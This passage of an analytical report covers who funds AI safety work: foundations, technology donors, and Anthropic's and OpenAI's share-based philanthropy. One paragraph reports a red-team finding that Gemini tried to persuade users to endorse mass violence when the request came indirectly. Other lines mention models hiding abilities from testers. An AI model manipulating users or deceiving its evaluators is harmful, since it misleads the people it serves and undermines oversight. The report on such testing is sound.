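If government is slow to fund a tool, donors who step in may delay it further. Reich called government "the missing actor" in Silicon Valley's plans for philanthropy. He argued that no donor can provide something to everyone forever, so a successful project must eventually spread through the market or, more likely, the state. He thought philanthropy should pay for long experiments that then "audition for public legitimacy", often through a request to a legislature to expand them.

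The EU's AI Office is a hard case for donors. It has a legal duty to enforce safety standards that cover manipulation by AI, but Founders Pledge judged that it lacked the capacity to do so. The charity therefore directed $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research, both nonprofits, for manipulation tests that the Office could use. The EU could easily afford $700,000, but it apparently couldn't get the tests ready before its August deadline. Without the grants, the Office might have begun enforcement with weaker tests, at the public's risk, but the grants also give it less reason to ask for a bigger budget next year.

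A third grant fits Reich's model better, because a government adopted something outsiders had already tried, at little cost. Founders Pledge gave $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, a research group that had created a common format for recording test results. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, has adopted the format.

If a donor withholds money to pressure a government into paying for a tool, the government may go without the tool instead. A donor can reduce the risk that an agency comes to depend on its money by funding the work for a fixed period, publishing what it costs, and asking the agency at the start who will pay when the grant ends. If the agency has no answer, the donor should expect a request for more money.

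### Whether free tools subsidise rich companies

FAR.AI also illustrates the other objection, because its work as a nonprofit improved a product of one of the world's richest companies. Its researchers found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused the same request when they made it directly. Google then built its own tests and cut the rate at which Gemini complied on those topics by more than 50 percentage points, according to Founders Pledge.

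Taxpayers can end up in the same position as donors. DARPA's *AI Forge* tells AI companies that the programme lets them "leverage the brainpower of the nation's top university talent".

Gemini's users gained from the work too, so the benefit to Google isn't a reason to regret it. The objection is strongest when the company would otherwise have paid. Google was the large developer most likely to do so, because it was the only one whose published safety framework tracked manipulation as a capability. Yet it built these tests only after outsiders had shown it the problem. Now that Google has them, a donor has little reason to pay for the same tests on Gemini again, except as an independent check.

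Donors can also pay for only part of a tool. Suppose, as before, that a detection tool costs $5 million and is worth $4 million to ten platforms together and $3 million to the public. A donor who covers the full cost spends $5 million for $3 million of public benefit, and most of the tool's value goes to the platforms. If the donor instead offers $1.1 million on condition that the platforms find the other $3.9 million, the platforms still gain $100,000 and the public gets the same tool.

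The offer works only if the platforms believe the donor will otherwise walk away. If they expect the donor to give in and pay for everything, they do better by waiting. Even if they believed the threat, hundreds of small platforms might fail to raise their share because each could free-ride on the others. ROOST's corporate backing suggests that large platforms, at least, will sometimes contribute.

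## Technology founders and foundations that pay for AI safety

Most philanthropic funding for AI safety comes from a few people who made fortunes in technology. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, a couple, provide most of it through Coefficient Giving. Another group of foundations funds work on harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, and on public access to the technology. The two biggest initiatives in that group have announced about $900 million in total, but had paid out very little of it by the summer of 2026.

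### From Skype to FTX

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, was among the first founders to pay for research on risks from advanced AI. Around 2009 he read essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine much smarter than people would probably be disastrous unless its makers solved some hard problems first. Over the next decade Tallinn gave Yudkowsky's research institute more than half a million dollars. In 2012 he gave nearly $200,000 to help start the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University.

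Elon Musk donated $10 million in January 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn had co-founded the year before. The institute held an open competition and in July awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects, an average of roughly $190,000 each. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, contributed about $1.2 million of that.

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and former journalist Cari Tuna. It made AI risk a priority in 2016 and gave $5.6 million that year to start a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2017 it promised $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, in one of its largest early grants for safety. The grant came with a board seat, through which Open Philanthropy hoped to influence OpenAI's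 approach to safety, and it helped OpenAI become one of the biggest developers of AI capabilities. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start a think tank on technology and security at Georgetown University.

Donors concerned with fairness and accountability organised at about the same time. In 2017 LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman and the Omidyar Network, which spends the fortune of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar, each put $10 million into a $27 million fund for research on the ethics and governance of AI. The Knight Foundation, whose wealth came from newspapers, added $5 million. In 2023 ten foundations, including Omidyar, Ford and MacArthur, promised more than $200 million for AI in the public interest.

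Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made the largest gift of the period. The creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, had sent him a huge number of tokens without asking him. In May 2021 he gave some of them to the Future of Life Institute, which valued the gift at about $665 million. The institute's grants in 2025 came to about 1 per cent of that sum, though it also spends money on its own campaigns. A donor's announced wealth is a poor guide to what applicants can expect in a given year.

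The FTX Future Fund committed money quickly and then could not pay. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the fund in February 2022. It planned to give at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, to projects on AI, pandemics and other long-term concerns. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million to 262 grants and investments. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

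Some grantees had hired staff or left jobs because they expected money that never came. Others had received money but could not safely spend it, because a bankrupt company's managers can sue to recover payments it made before its collapse. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began, said it would return $1.25 million. In 2023 FTX's new managers went to court to get records of $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety had received. Effective Ventures, which housed several effective altruism projects, agreed to pay back about $27 million.

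Open Philanthropy invited FTX's grantees to apply for help, but it paused most new commitments in these fields for more than two months while it decided how much more selective to become. FTX's collapse had removed the main alternative to Open Philanthropy when more people needed another funder.

### The main donors in 2026

The table lists the largest donors whose money does not come mainly from shares in AI companies, using figures from Manifund's bulletin. It excludes the OpenAI Foundation, which expects to become one of the largest donors.

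| Donor | Source of the money | Main aim in AI | Amount | Way in on 1 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Moskovitz and Tuna (Facebook and Asana) | Reducing catastrophic risks | $409 million in 2025; $1 billion budget in 2026 for all catastrophic risks | Open calls for training, events and new organisations |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | Reducing risks from advanced AI | Over $60 million in 2025; an earlier aim of $200 million for 2026 | No open call |
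| Macroscopic | Its own funds; it also invests for profit | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems | $30 million in 2025; up to $100 million in 2026 | Email, but most proposals get no reply |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors in several countries | Safety work and international cooperation in Europe and Asia | Over $60 million by August 2026; about $100 million planned for the year | No unsolicited requests |
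| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn (Skype) and, since 2026, Moskovitz | Human survival, including limits on AI | $34 million in 2025; $63 million in its main round of 2026 | Application for a Speculation Grant |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt (Google) | Academic research | $10 million in 2025; perhaps $20 million in 2026 | No open call on AI safety |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Jan Beckers (technology investing) | Individuals and young organisations | €50 million over three to seven years | Rolling applications |

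Macroscopic's $100 million also covers animal welfare and democracy, so the amount for AI safety is smaller. Longview has taken down the hiring page that stated its $200 million goal and now says only that 2026 will be "substantially bigger" than 2025.

Coefficient's staff find most of its grants themselves. Outsiders can answer its calls for proposals on training and events, for which it promises a decision within three months. They can also propose founding an organisation through Project Tailwind, which Coefficient launched in September 2026. Tailwind offers between $200,000 and $2 million to test an idea, and potentially $200 million or more to an organisation ready to expand. Coefficient automatically rejects Tailwind submissions that are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI or appear to be written by AI.

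AI safety is one of about a dozen causes that Coefficient supports. Reid (2026) reports in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient and Good Ventures have committed $4.5 billion to global health programmes recommended by GiveWell for 2026 to 2028. The 2026 share is $1 billion, the same as Coefficient's budget for all catastrophic risks. Reid explains that Moskovitz and Tuna want to give their money away faster. If Coefficient turns down a safety project, it is therefore probably because its staff were unconvinced, and waiting for the donors to have more to spend is unlikely to help.

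At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, about 40 people each have a budget of $400,000 to $500,000 for quick "Speculation Grants". Manifund reports that more than 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in the fund's past rounds had received one, so an applicant usually has to convince one of these people before the main evaluators consider the proposal. Tallinn's priorities include safety certificates for data centres, off-switches and speed limits on AI development, so the fund may suit projects that an AI company would not want to succeed.

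Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. It normally finds its own grantees but sometimes publishes a call for applications. One such call, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, run jointly with Macroscopic, offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer. Most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million. The first application took under an hour, and the funders promised a final decision within eight weeks. Applications closed on 23 October.

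Schmidt Sciences suits university researchers, who can wait for a formal call. Its wider AI programme emphasises useful applications and faster progress more than safety, so only part of its AI budget is relevant here. Beckers's fund is a better option for people without an institution. It asks for a CV and a proposal of one to three pages, aims to give a first response within 21 days, and supports people rather than fixed projects. Its foundation has previously funded Apollo Research.

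### Donors who start from present harms

Humanity AI is a coalition of ten US foundations that wants ordinary people to have more say over AI. Some members have money from technology fortunes, including the Omidyar Network, the Packard Foundation (from Hewlett-Packard) and the Kapor Foundation (from the software company Lotus). Others, such as the Ford and Mellon foundations, have money from much older fortunes. The coalition promised $500 million over five years when it launched in October 2025, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI*.

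Its first grants were much smaller. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, from May 2026, includes in its total $10 million for an open call that had not yet begun, so the coalition had awarded only $8 million. Ten organisations received $500,000 each, including the AI Now Institute, which studies how AI affects workers and government, and the Pulitzer Center, which trains journalists to report on AI. The other $3 million went to AI Civics, a project led by the research institute Data & Society, which plans discussions in public libraries about how communities can influence AI.

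That $8 million is 1.6 per cent of the promised $500 million. Spending the full sum evenly over five years would mean $100 million a year, so the coalition's joint grants are well behind that pace. Its members may also make their own grants towards the total, in which case the true figure is higher. Six of the ten members also belonged to the group that promised $200 million in 2023, so adding the two promises together could count some grants twice.

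Current AI, which launched at a summit in Paris in February 2025, aims to build a free "public option" for AI. France provided €100 million. The main philanthropic funders were Ford, MacArthur, McGovern and Omidyar's AI Collaborative, according to Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025). Google DeepMind and Salesforce also contributed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*, put total commitments at over $400 million and the target at $2.5 billion over five years. As of July 2026, Current AI had only just started spending.

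Not all of that spending will count as safety spending. MacArthur Foundation's *New partnership to promote public interest AI* lists three areas for funding: local datasets, open standards and tools, and accountability, which includes auditing. Auditing makes AI safer. Funding a free model for farmers whose language commercial products handle badly makes AI more widely available, so it is capability spending by the definition used earlier. A donor can reasonably value both, but a ratio of safety to capability spending would count auditing as safety and the free model as capability.

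The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which spends the fortune of the founder of the technology publisher IDG, has paid out more than either coalition. The foundation's *As the World Races to Accelerate AI* reports $75.8 million across 149 grants in 2025, and $500 million over the past decade. The 2025 total exceeds what Longview directed to AI that year, but much of it pays for using AI well rather than testing or restraining it. For example, Open Climate Fix received $900,000 to help fit renewable energy into India's electricity grids. Grants closer to safety infrastructure include $750,000 to Audere for tools that evaluate health advice from language models, and $500,000 to Common Sense Media to assess the risks AI products pose to young people.

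The Omidyar Network, Knight and the Mozilla Foundation spread their AI grants across programmes on data, journalism and digital rights, so their yearly totals are hard to compare with Coefficient's. Omidyar Network's *Introducing the initiatives supported by the Data Empowerment Fund* describes a dataset of stereotypes for testing language technology and a project with content moderators in Kenya to document their working conditions. Mozilla Foundation's *The Data Futures Lab welcomes its 2024 Infrastructure Fund awardees* lists among the recipients researchers in Pretoria who are designing a data licence meant to prevent exploitation of the communities that supply the data.

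Grantees in this field can also lose a funder abruptly. The European AI & Society Fund, which pools money from foundations, reviewed proposals from 24 of its grantees, renewed 14 and ended its support for the other 10, according to its *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations*. The 14 shared €1.8 million, or about €130,000 each, which pays for two or three employees in many European cities.

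### Where the two groups differ and overlap

Donors such as Coefficient and Tallinn focus on the worst outcomes AI could cause. They reason that if advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower most people, even a small reduction in that risk is worth a great deal, and that waiting for victims to prove the danger would be too late. Humanity AI's ten members are more concerned with people whom AI affects now and who have little power over it. Katy Knight, who runs one of those members, the Siegel Family Endowment, said in the endowment's *Who Controls AI?* that AI's future "isn't a technical problem to be solved by engineers" but a democratic challenge.

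Both views have weaknesses. Estimates of catastrophic risk depend on forecasts and laboratory experiments, and a small group of wealthy technologists has had outsized influence over which forecasts are taken seriously. Letting affected communities set the agenda works badly for a danger that no community has yet experienced. Officials can learn from a library discussion how residents feel about facial recognition, but not whether a model is hiding its abilities from testers.

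The disagreement affects which projects can get funded. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) offered $75,000 to $1 million to US projects led by communities in education, work or culture, and excluded projects that are mainly research. A laboratory studying deception in language models would have had little chance. A union that wants to audit the software that assigns its members' shifts could apply to Humanity AI, but Coefficient's Project Tailwind would reject the proposal because it has nothing to do with catastrophe.

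The two groups' funding overlaps most often in evaluation. Humanity AI listed audits and "evaluations that center overlooked communities" among the projects it wanted. The European fund gave €179,400 to Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation, to develop tests for chatbots that handle communication between governments and citizens. A program that measures how often a model misleads its users could help both a welfare office and a laboratory worried about agents that lie to their operators. Its developer could apply to both kinds of donor if each proposal described a real use.

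They also overlap on international cooperation and online safety. The Packard Foundation gave $450,000 over two years to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where scientists from different countries discuss how to reduce risks from AI, according to Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. Astralis has a similar aim. ROOST's backers include Knight and McGovern as well as Eric Schmidt. Shared software for catching abuse appeals to donors with different views of advanced AI because it helps people now and doesn't require donors to agree about the future.

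### How much depends on one donor

Coefficient supplied $409 million of the $566 million that Manifund's listed donors gave in 2025, or 72 per cent. The share falls to 67 per cent without Coefficient's fund for global catastrophic risks, and rises to 84 per cent if Coefficient's public database still lacks half of its grants. Including all of McGovern's giving would lower the share from 72 to 64 per cent, although most people would not call all of it safety spending.

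Economists often measure a market's concentration by adding the squares of the sellers' market shares. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the number of equal-sized sellers that would produce the same concentration. For AI safety donors in 2025, the sum is about 0.54, so funding was as concentrated as it would be with 1.8 equal donors.

Small projects can often survive a refusal from Coefficient, but in practice Coefficient has decided which safety organisations could become large. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's average grant in 2025 was about $390,000, enough for a small team, but an organisation that needed $5 million a year would have needed about 13 grants of that size. The listed donors other than Coefficient gave $157 million in total, of which only about $42 million came from funds that take general applications. Coefficient's 2025 grant to Redwood Research was larger than the Survival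 and Flourishing Fund's total recommendations that year.

A refusal may also make it harder to raise money elsewhere, if other donors assume that Coefficient's specialists found a flaw. That assumption is often reasonable, because 43 of Coefficient's staff work on AI grants, while Manifund has about two people in total. A large donor can afford experts and can pay for an expensive project by itself, which a dozen small donors would struggle to arrange. But one team's mistakes, or its caution about politics, then affect the whole field.

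Donors' plans for 2026 would spread the money more widely. Coefficient's share of expected giving would fall to 54 per cent, and giving would be as concentrated as if it came from three equal donors. Coefficient's share would be 37 per cent if half of its budget went to risks other than AI, and 62 per cent if its whole budget went to AI and the OpenAI Foundation paid nothing this year.

Applicants also have better odds. Funds that take general applications expect to give about $142 million in 2026, more than three times as much as in 2025. One of them, Lightcone Commons, is a new scheme in which several donors rely on a shared panel of evaluators. It expects to grant about $45 million in its first round.

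Much of this money, however, comes from familiar donors. Moskovitz and Tallinn together funded the Survival and Flourishing Fund's entire main round, and Lightcone Commons named both among its first funders at its launch. Applicants whom Coefficient has declined can still benefit from applying to these funds, because different evaluators may disagree with Coefficient's staff. But the funds offer no protection if Moskovitz loses his fortune or his interest in AI. When FTX collapsed, a project with three grants that all traced back to Bankman-Fried was no safer than a project with one.

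Most of the expected rise in giving between 2025 and 2026 comes from existing donors. Coefficient accounts for 46 per cent of it, and Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis, which all gave before 2026, account for another 24 per cent. Among new donors, Beckers's €50 million comes to between €7 million and €17 million a year, at most about 1 per cent of the 2026 total. Pledges can also fail without fraud. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency founder Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found that the money seems not to have arrived.

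The OpenAI Foundation is by far the biggest new funder, but it does not take applications for AI safety work, and its wealth depends on the value of OpenAI. An evaluator that refuses money from AI companies, as METR does, would have trouble treating the foundation as an alternative to Coefficient.

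## Money from the shares of AI companies

The OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic, and Anthropic's founders and employees hold or have pledged shares worth roughly $400 billion for the public benefit. That is about 700 times what the donors in Manifund's table gave to AI safety in 2025. The owners have promised almost none of it to safety, and much of it will take years to turn into grants.

### From a pledge to a grant

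Someone has to sell shares before a charity can use them to pay a researcher's salary, and money can be lost both before and after the sale. The table shows what could happen to $100 worth of shares between a pledge and a safety grant. The percentages are invented, but the cause of each loss or delay is real.

| Step | What goes wrong | Left of the $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | The donor decides to keep a fifth of the shares | $80 |
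| Listing and end of sale restrictions | The price falls by a fifth before the donor can sell | $64 |
| Transfer to a charity or fund | The shares sit in an account for years | $64, but later |
| Sale | Selling a large block lowers the price by 5 per cent | $60.80 |
| Payout | The fund spends only a tenth of its money each year | $6.08 a year |
| Choice of cause | Three-quarters of the grants go to other causes | $1.52 a year |

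*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the IPO price. At the rates in the table, that pledge would produce about $1.7 billion a year for AI safety, slightly less than the $1.85 billion that the funders listed by Manifund expected to give in 2026.

The founders could also give much less. According to 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (2026), a Japanese account of the company's final prospectus, the pledge is not legally binding and each founder may withdraw it. The timing, size and recipients of the gifts depend on taxes, the market and the founder's circumstances. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

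Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, at a value of about $1.5 trillion. The listing created a market where charities can eventually sell shares, but it gave them no money directly. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion of the nearly $120 billion investors paid, for general purposes including computing. About $2 billion went to existing shareholders who sold. The first effect of the listing was therefore to pay for more capability spending.

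Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Companies usually impose such restrictions so that insiders don't all sell at once. The shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, 7 per cent above the offer price of $83, but the value of donated shares to a charity depends on the price when it can sell them.

Employees who want to give will often put shares into a donor-advised fund, and Anthropic has partnered with Daffy, a company that provides these funds. Giving shares is cheaper than selling them and giving the cash, because a seller in California can lose more than a third of the gain to tax. But once the shares are in the fund, the donor has no deadline for recommending grants.

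Selling also takes time. According to Anthropic (2026), the founders' pledge covers about 1.35 billion shares at the offer price, more than the 1.127 billion sold in the public offering. Anthropic says in the prospectus that sales by charities could push the price down. Charities can avoid this by selling gradually, but they risk the price falling in the meantime.

Finally, donors have many causes to choose from. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose writings influenced many technology donors, told Pollard that the new wealth was a rare chance to reduce extreme poverty. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that at least one of Anthropic's founders will give to Trump Accounts, a US savings programme for children.

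### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns about 26 per cent of OpenAI and can appoint the company's board. Bradley Olson of Axios valued the stake at about $130 billion in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026). The newsletter The Counterfactual put it at $180 billion, and Chuzeville, whose model of future giving appears below, at $221.5 billion. These estimates correspond to valuations of OpenAI ranging from $500 billion to about $850 billion. The difference between the highest and lowest estimates is about 160 times what Manifund's donors gave in 2025.

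The OpenAI Foundation has spent little of its wealth so far. By late September 2026 it had made seven commitments totalling $815 million and paid out nearly $200 million. Even at the lowest valuation, the payments come to less than 0.2 per cent of its stake. A payout of 5 per cent, roughly what US law requires of a private foundation, would be $6.5 billion a year. The foundation has been rich only since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, so its spending may still speed up.

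The OpenAI Foundation's three programmes cover life sciences, support for civil society and AI resilience. Model safety is one part of the AI resilience programme, which also covers the effects of AI on young people and defences against biological threats and cyberattacks. The programme's planned grants of more than $130 million are worth 0.1 per cent of the foundation's stake in OpenAI. The foundation had not published a list of these grants by 1 November, so outsiders could not tell how much would go to model safety. In September, it did announce projects on voice technology, public health data and forecasts for small farmers.

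The foundation has few people to judge safety proposals. Manifund found three publicly named staff working on AI resilience, one of them the head of biological defence. The foundation was recruiting for 15 jobs, including a programme officer for model safety. In September it added Paul Christiano, who knows the field well, to its board. He founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began.

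### Anthropic's fund, pledges and matching

On 18 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would put 5 per cent of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, "subject to stockholder approval". Eight days later it told US regulators that it had already contributed the shares, about 847 million of them. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which compares the two documents, found no mention of a vote in the later one. The final prospectus in November also described the transfer as complete, but it remains unclear whether stockholders voted.

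Those shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. Anthropic's board may add up to 2 per cent of the company, or nothing, each time the share price rises 50 per cent above the previous milestone, starting from $83. The first two milestones are therefore $124.50 and $186.75. To meet a milestone, the share price has to close above it on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days and average more than it over the last ten days. At $124.50, a further 2 per cent would be worth roughly $45 billion.

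Anthropic wholly owns the fund, which is a limited liability company. Anthropic's board decides who gets money until it approves separate rules for the fund, and then four managers take over, 日本時事新聞 reported. The managers are Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, and Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust that elects most of the board.

Anthropic has promised none of the fund's money to AI safety. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives the effects of AI on jobs as an example of what the fund might address, through large gifts to nonprofits or direct payments to people. The company keeps its safety research in-house because that work also has commercial value. The fund could still support outside safety work, though some evaluators, such as METR, would refuse the money.

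Anthropic's employees may be a better prospect. About half take part in a scheme under which the company matches the shares they pledge to charity. For early hires, Anthropic gave three shares for every one they pledged, according to Olson. An early employee who pledged 10,000 shares would have directed 40,000 to charity, worth $3.3 million at the offer price. The scheme cost Anthropic $541 million in 2025 and $2.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic issues new shares to cover this, so the cost falls on other shareholders, who end up owning a slightly smaller part of the company.

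Anthropic says that the fund, the founders' pledge and the employee scheme will together devote roughly 20 per cent of its shares to the public good. Those shares are worth about $280 billion at the offer price. Subtracting $70 billion for the fund and $112 billion for the founders leaves about $100 billion for employees' pledges and the company's matching shares. This estimate is rough because Anthropic rounded the 20 per cent and has not said how it divides. But even if the true figure is only half as large, Anthropic's employees will direct more money than most of the world's large foundations.

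Some of these donors will probably give to AI safety. Several of the founders and employees have ties to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI safety as a leading cause and also favours global health and animal welfare. None of the pledges described so far commits money to any of these causes.

### Estimates of what safety will receive

In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, who leads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that the AI boom had created about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Ransohoff thought these assets could support $37 billion to $100 billion of giving a year, across all causes. Chuzeville points out that this would be 6 to 16 per cent of everything Americans gave to charity in 2025.

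The asset figure of $370 billion now looks conservative, because Anthropic's $280 billion and the lowest valuation of the OpenAI Foundation's stake already add up to $410 billion. The spending figure is more ambitious, because donors would have to give away 10 to 27 per cent of the $370 billion each year. A foundation that paid out 5 per cent of that amount would give $18.5 billion, half of Ransohoff's lower estimate of annual spending.

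Chuzeville's model, published in July 2026, estimates how much of this wealth could reach AI safety, narrowly defined. The main result includes two sources, the OpenAI Foundation's stake and $78.3 billion from Anthropic's founders. The estimate depends on assumptions about when the owners can sell, how much they pay out and how much of that goes to safety. In the middle scenario, annual safety funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and then stays level.

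| Year | Funding available | What the field could spend well |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $6.84 billion | $0.92 billion |
| 2033 | $6.84 billion | at least $6.84 billion |
| 2035 | $6.84 billion | $14.86 billion |

Between 2028 and 2032, about $20 billion would have to wait or go elsewhere. Chuzeville calls this a scenario and not a forecast. The 2028 jump comes from assuming that both sources become easy to sell in the same year. Anthropic's shares became tradable in November 2026, so its founders' giving could rise sooner. The founders are also richer than Chuzeville assumed. Changing only their wealth, from $78.3 billion to $112 billion, raises the 2028 figure to about $8.4 billion.

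The assumption about which causes the money goes to is more doubtful. In the middle scenario, Anthropic's founders supply $3.68 billion a year for safety, or 4.7 per cent of their pool. If they gave away a tenth of the pool each year, nearly half of those gifts would have to go to safety. The OpenAI Foundation supplies $3.17 billion, which would be 29 per cent of its grants at a 5 per cent payout. If the founders pay out 10 per cent and the foundation 5 per cent, and each gives a tenth of that to safety, the total is only $1.9 billion a year, close to what donors already expected to give in 2026.

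### Absorptive capacity

Chuzeville's lower figure, $0.92 billion, is an estimate of the field's absorptive capacity in 2028, meaning how much money it could spend well that year given its people, managers and computing access. If donors offer more, weak projects get money or strong ones get more than they can use.

A sum of $6.84 billion would be too much at first, because it comes to $6.2 million for each of the 1,100 people who worked on AI safety in 2025. New organisations need founders, and new researchers need supervision from experienced ones, who would then have less time for their own research.

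The $0.92 billion estimate for 2028 is probably too low, because Manifund's listed funders expected to give twice that in 2026. Unless those funders are already wasting a lot of money, the estimate is low because Chuzeville defines safety narrowly. It is 4.2 times the $0.22 billion that Chuzeville gives for 2025. Applying the same multiple to Manifund's $566 million gives about $2.4 billion.

Chuzeville also assumes that capacity will grow by nearly 50 per cent a year after 2028. The field's workforce grew by about 40 per cent a year between 2022 and 2025. If capacity grew at that rate instead, it would catch up with $6.84 billion in 2034 rather than 2033. At 25 per cent a year, it would take until 2037, and the backlog would be much larger.

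One bottleneck is the number of grantmakers. The Counterfactual estimates that the whole field has 30 to 60 of them, and reports that three investigators at Coefficient Giving handled $140 million of grants for technical research in a year. At that rate, about $47 million each, distributing $6.84 billion in a year would take nearly 150 investigators. Julian Hazell, a Coefficient grantmaker quoted in the newsletter, wrote that his team had roughly tripled both its staff and its grants while the impact of each dollar stayed about the same. If so, good projects had been going unfunded for lack of people to assess them. But Hazell was judging his own team's grants, many of which were too recent to have produced results.

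Other funders have also found more to support than they planned. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend $14 million to $28 million in its main round of 2026 but recommended $63 million. Lightcone Commons first expected a round of $15 million to $25 million and later expected about $45 million. Donors' willingness to fund the extra projects doesn't prove that the projects were good. According to Manifund, Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company that organises the Survival and Flourishing Fund's larger round, said that the process had caused confusion and delays.

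Donors in a hurry may prefer causes that can spend money easily. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, needs recipients to have mobile phones, so in 2026 it raised investment for a supply chain that can deliver many more phones at about $15 each. AI safety has no equally simple way to expand, because it can't just buy more experienced researchers. Chuzeville's $20 billion backlog might therefore go to poor households instead of AI safety, which would be a loss for the field but not necessarily for the world.

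### Proposals to spend more at once

One response is to spend on things that don't need many safety researchers. The Counterfactual proposes putting billions into films, advertising and political campaigns, industries that already know how to use large budgets. It argues that safety research has little effect unless laws make companies apply it, and that most Americans favour such laws but don't base their votes on the issue. In a Yale poll from the spring of 2026, voters ranked AI near the bottom of 30 issues. The AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the Center for AI Safety's political arm spent $310,000.

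One of the plan's own examples shows that such spending can easily fail. A documentary called *The AI Doc* had an Oscar-winning director and good reviews but took only about $713,000 at the US box office, or roughly 64,000 tickets. The newsletter attributes this to poor distribution and notes that Netflix put *The Social Dilemma*, a film about social media, in front of 100 million households. But Netflix chose that film, and funding can't guarantee that it will choose another.

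Much of the new money couldn't pay for the political part of the plan. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, and US law bars charities from supporting candidates. Anthropic's founders could spend their own money, but the Trump White House already criticises effective altruism and its links to Anthropic. A large campaign funded by the founders would give opponents a reason to dismiss AI safety as a company's political project.

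One commenter on the plan objected more broadly that the public will have no significant voice in how these foundations spend their money, and that safety work that AI companies fund will serve the companies' owners. Another liked the plan but suggested starting with $1 million for six months of trials, then proposing how to spend $100 million. That would delay the large campaign by half a year, but it would show which messages change people's minds before donors pay to broadcast them.

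The newsletter also suggests increasing the field's capacity by training grantmakers, building computing clusters and hiring senior researchers away from AI companies at $500,000 to $1 million a year. Spending on computing can grow quickly without many new staff. Giving each of the field's 600 technical researchers $1 million of computing a year would cost $600 million. Hiring is slower, and 200 researchers at the top salary would cost $200 million a year. This would also take them out of capability research, which would appeal to donors who want AI to develop more slowly, but the same salaries could draw experts out of public institutes.

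Any money left over would go into prizes and an endowment. A prize needs fewer grantmakers, because the sponsor judges a finished result and doesn't have to predict who will achieve it. But it suits teams that can afford to work for years without pay, which excludes many small nonprofits. An endowment would solve the backlog by investing the unspent money. At a 5 per cent payout, $20 billion would provide $1 billion a year. Donors who expect the greatest danger within a few years would see little use in an endowment, because most of the money would arrive after that.

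### If AI share prices fall

Donors who wait to spend risk their shares losing value. Suppose a fund owns $10 billion of one AI company's shares and pays out 5 per cent of its value each year, or $500 million. If the price falls by 80 per cent, the fund has $2 billion left and pays out $100 million a year. The Nasdaq's main index fell by nearly that much between 2000 and 2002.

Existing promises make the fall worse for new applicants. If the fund had promised its grantees $300 million a year for three years, it would owe them $900 million out of its remaining $2 billion, and it might stop making new grants. Many endowments limit sudden cuts by basing each payout on the fund's average value over three years. The fund would then pay about $367 million in the first year after the fall, $233 million in the second and $100 million in the third, if the price stayed low and payouts did not reduce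 the fund. Grantees would have time to adjust, but the fund would have to sell nearly a fifth of its shares at the low price to make the first payment.

Selling early is better protection. If the fund had sold half its shares before the fall and held the $5 billion in cash, it would have $6 billion afterwards and could pay $300 million a year. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders would find this harder with tens of billions of dollars of shares, because large sales lower the price and investors may read a founder's sale as a loss of confidence.

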